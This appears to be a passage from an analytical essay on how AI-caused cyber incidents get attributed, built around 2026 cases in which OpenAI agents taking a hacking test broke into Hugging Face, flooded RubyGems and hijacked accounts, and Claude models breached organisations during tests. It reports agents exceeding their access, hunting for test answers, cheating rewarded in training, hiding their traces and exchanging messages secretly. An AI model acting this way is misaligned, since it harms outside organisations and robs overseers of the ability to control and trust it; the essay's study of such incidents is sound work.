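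According to Anthropic's description to the court, the Pentagon tested Claude by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its replies with a baseline and with human answers. The testers were therefore in much the same position as the team that failed. They would probably have needed Anthropic's training records and its engineers' help to do better, but by March the Pentagon was calling the company a hostile party.

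## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, and who was suspected first

While the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over what Claude might do in a war, AI agents that Anthropic and OpenAI were training or testing broke into other organisations' computers. Neither company had intended this. The victims could see that something had attacked them but not what, so these incidents offer some evidence of whom people suspect when an AI attacks without anyone telling it to.

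### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the internal systems of Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and, according to OpenAI (2026), were looking for the answers.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but the company did not know which model was responsible. It suggested "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and jailbreaking means getting round its refusals. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. Under either explanation, the model could have been American, but an attacker would have been using it. Hugging Face did not mention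 the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own model during a test.

OpenAI did not suspect itself either. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity on their own network, which they traced to agents taking the hacking test, but they still saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the breach, and had also come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

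OpenAI identified the culprit nine days after the break-in began. It did so because it was monitoring its own agents and could compare findings with the victim, not because anyone had worked through a list of suspects.

OpenAI could have acted much sooner. One of its teams had noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July did not realise that agents had been secretly exchanging messages, or what this meant. Similarly, evidence about Enigma did not reach Germany's chief codebreaker in 1939.

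On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious network activity to agents taking the same hacking test, and advised that there was no need to stop it. A government could also correctly blame its own AI but fail to treat its behaviour as dangerous, especially if its staff were used to seeing odd behaviour in tests.

### Four months to identify the RubyGems attacker

RubyGems is a public library of code for Ruby programmers. On 11 May agents began flooding it with packages, and it closed registration to new users for four days. Many of the packages collected publicly available documents from the websites of British local councils.

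The security company Socket described the campaign two days later, in a post by Edwards (2026), in *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*. Blizine (2026), which reproduces an article from the security news site Dark Reading, quotes the explanations that Socket considered:

- spam
- a trial version of a program that spreads itself
- an automated scraper, or program that copies web pages, using RubyGems for storage
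- a deliberate test of how easily someone could abuse a code library

The term "scraper" described what the agents were doing fairly well, but Socket did not suggest that an AI developer had lost control of them. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti dietro l’attacco a RubyGems di maggio*, the people dealing with the incident took it for granted that humans were responsible.

The Nightingale Collective, a non-profit AI safety group, published evidence on 11 September that the agents belonged to OpenAI. CNA's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this the same day. One clue had been visible all along, as hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*.

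Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, gave more weight to the files the agents had collected. They were much like those sought by agents on an old German wiki, and OpenAI had already acknowledged those agents as its own. He was right, because anyone can type "oai" into a form, including someone who wants to frame OpenAI. In a war, investigators would have more reason to fear a forgery, and might dismiss accurate evidence against their own AI as the enemy's work.

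Willison also asked whether OpenAI had failed to find the attack in its records or had known about it and kept quiet. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees learned of their AI's role only after the Nightingale Collective found it (republished in The Straits Times as *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*). The same article reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts on 13 May and apparently used them to look for weaknesses in the site. In August, OpenAI had disclosed part of that day's activity.

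*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three similar break-ins, which happened during tests dating back to April. The company disclosed a fourth in September.

| Incident | Began | Publicly attributed | Delay | Who identified or disclosed the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July | 21 July | 10 days | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help |
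| Probing of Hugging Face | 13 May | Partly in August, more fully in September | 3 to 4 months | OpenAI, then an independent researcher |
| RubyGems | 11 May | 11 September | 4 months | The Nightingale Collective |
| Three organisations entered by Anthropic's models | April, at the earliest | 30 July | Up to about 4 months | Anthropic |

The table probably makes attribution look easier than it is, because it can include only solved cases. According to TecnoAndroid, the RubyGems incident happened before six others involving OpenAI but came to light after them.

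### Did anyone blame a foreign state?

None of these early accounts blamed a foreign government. Hugging Face referred to an "attacker" and reported the incident to law enforcement. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI's admission, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) treated the breach as a sign that hackers were moving from AI-assisted attacks to AI-led ones. Socket did not include espionage among its explanations, even though the packages were collecting government documents.

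These incidents suggest that investigators tend to assume a person carried out an attack on purpose, but they do not show that people automatically blame an enemy. In a war, officials are already inclined to read accidents as enemy plans, so they could easily assume that person is an enemy agent.

Willison quotes a comment from the RubyGems packages in which an agent described its own code as a "malicious crawler/exfil" for documents from Southwark, a London borough. "Exfil" is short for exfiltration, which means secretly copying data out of a system. If Britain had been at war, officials who read that comment might reasonably have suspected foreign spies, though the agent was presumably just doing a research task.

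Hugging Face, an American company, also depended on Chinese AI to investigate the attack by American AI. It first tried leading Western models, but they refused because its requests contained real attack commands. The Hacker News reports that the company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. In a war with China, an American agency would probably not be allowed to do this, which might slow its investigation. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and check a suitable model before they need one.

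### Why one's own AI becomes a less likely suspect in wartime

Even unbiased officials would have reason to suspect their own AI less during a war. Suppose an intruder enters a government network, takes the answers to a technical test and ignores much more valuable files. The officials estimate that 60 per cent of intrusions by their own AI would look like this, compared with 10 per cent of those by the enemy and 5 per cent of those by criminals.

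In peacetime the government suffers ten intrusions a year, five by the enemy, one by its own AI and four by criminals. In wartime the number by the enemy rises to 45 and the others stay the same. Multiplying the number of intrusions by the chance that each would look like this one gives the number of matching cases.

| Suspect | Matching cases a year in peace | Probability in peace | Matching cases a year in war | Probability in war |
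|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | 0.5 | 38% | 4.5 | 85% |
| Own AI | 0.6 | 46% | 0.6 | 11% |
| Criminals | 0.2 | 15% | 0.2 | 4% |

The government's own AI breaks into the network as often in wartime as in peacetime, but it is the leading suspect only in peacetime and a minor one in wartime. The enemy attacks more during a war, which makes intrusions by the government's AI harder to pick out.

An enemy image would make this worse. If officials thought the enemy so devious that 20 per cent of its intrusions would look like this, they would put the probability that their own AI was responsible at only 6 per cent. If they never considered their own AI, no evidence could make them suspect it. They would divide the blame between the enemy and criminals alone, which would make them more confident in their conclusion. In wartime, they would be 96 per cent sure that the enemy was responsible.

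But a government at war would probably use more AI. If this tripled the number of intrusions by its own AI, the probability that its own AI was responsible would rise from 11 to 28 per cent. The enemy would still be the most likely culprit, but officials could hardly justify ignoring their own systems.

They could also get better evidence by searching their own AI's records for the password the intruder used. Suppose they have a 90 per cent chance of finding it if their AI was responsible, and a 1 per cent chance of finding it through coincidence or forgery if it was not. Finding the password would then raise the probability that their AI was responsible from 11 to 92 per cent, even in wartime. OpenAI and Hugging Face made a similar check on 20 July, when they compared credentials.

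A search like this probably takes little enough effort to be worthwhile even when the AI is an unlikely suspect. Officials who investigated only the leading suspect would run the search in peacetime but not in wartime. Not finding the password would be less reassuring if the AI could alter its records. CNA reports that many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to hide what they had done.

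### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's response is good evidence that an organisation in a competitive industry can become suspicious of its own AI. It began stopping the hacking test on 19 July and blocked it completely the next day. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack, though it later found one more version running and shut that down on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Unlike the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, these restrictions responded to something a model had done and applied to the model itself.

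OpenAI also looked for misalignment by reviewing records of millions of past attempts at tasks in training and tests. It found that one training run had increasingly rewarded complicated forms of cheating. It concluded that the agents' behaviour was misaligned and that this, along with weak security, had contributed to the attack.

Giving up the model was a small sacrifice, since OpenAI had never planned to release it. Similarly, the German navy could give up its Metox receivers and still send its U-boats to sea. Delaying the training of its most advanced models was a greater sacrifice for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of this training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reports that in September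 the company again paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites.

These pauses happened despite commercial competition and rivalry with China. But OpenAI was under great public pressure by then, and carrying on might have hurt its reputation more. The pauses also came after the damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings.

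### Investigators from outside

OpenAI asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to study how the agents had behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of METR and Redwood's analysis as 91 pages and that of OpenAI's own report as 37. But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to cover only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the events of May.

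The Nightingale Collective and Wiedermann-Moeller had no such restriction, and they found further incidents. They resembled Representative Holifield's committee, which raised doubts about nuclear weapons in Europe that the commanders did not share. Investigators chosen by the people they investigate can be honest and thorough, but they may not be free to follow all the evidence.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, according to the Axios article *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). This shows that an American politician can scrutinise American AI during a rivalry with China. The investigation is weaker evidence than OpenAI's pauses, because opening one does not require anyone to give up a useful system.

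### A channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, along with a broader dialogue on AI. According to Reuters, the next exchange was due by November. By agreeing to the channel, the two governments implied that an AI might cause an international incident that neither had ordered.

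If an American agent broke into a Chinese ministry during a test, Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened before Beijing retaliated, but only if it already knew that the agent was responsible. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face breach, and four months passed before anyone connected them with RubyGems. With a similar delay, Beijing might respond long before Washington could explain.

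Chinese officials would also have to believe the explanation. A government that had ordered an attack could pretend that its AI had acted alone, so an admission would need evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face could settle the question by comparing credentials and server names. Rival governments would be much more reluctant to compare such details, because doing so might reveal how their networks work and what their security services had noticed.

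### Would the same happen in a war?

These incidents took place during intense rivalry, but not in a war between major powers. OpenAI could pause training for a few weeks, losing money and delaying its research. A government might not be able to withdraw an AI that was defending its networks against daily attacks. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what officials would do if stopping an AI could lead to deaths.

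Secrecy would also make attribution harder. Hugging Face announced the breach three days after it ended, so OpenAI knew there was an incident to ask about. A defence ministry might not tell anyone about a breach. The Nightingale Collective and Wiedermann-Moeller had no official role, and few outsiders could have examined a classified network. An enemy whose network was breached would not want to help the other side's investigators, and might assume the attack was deliberate.

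An alarm that detected strange activity on OpenAI's own network led the company to its own agents. It did not depend on help from Hugging Face or on any theory about who had attacked it. A government could keep such alarms running throughout a war, but it would also need staff with the authority to stop an AI when an alarm went off. OpenAI's staff had received a similar alarm on 27 June, found their own agents responsible, and let the test continue.
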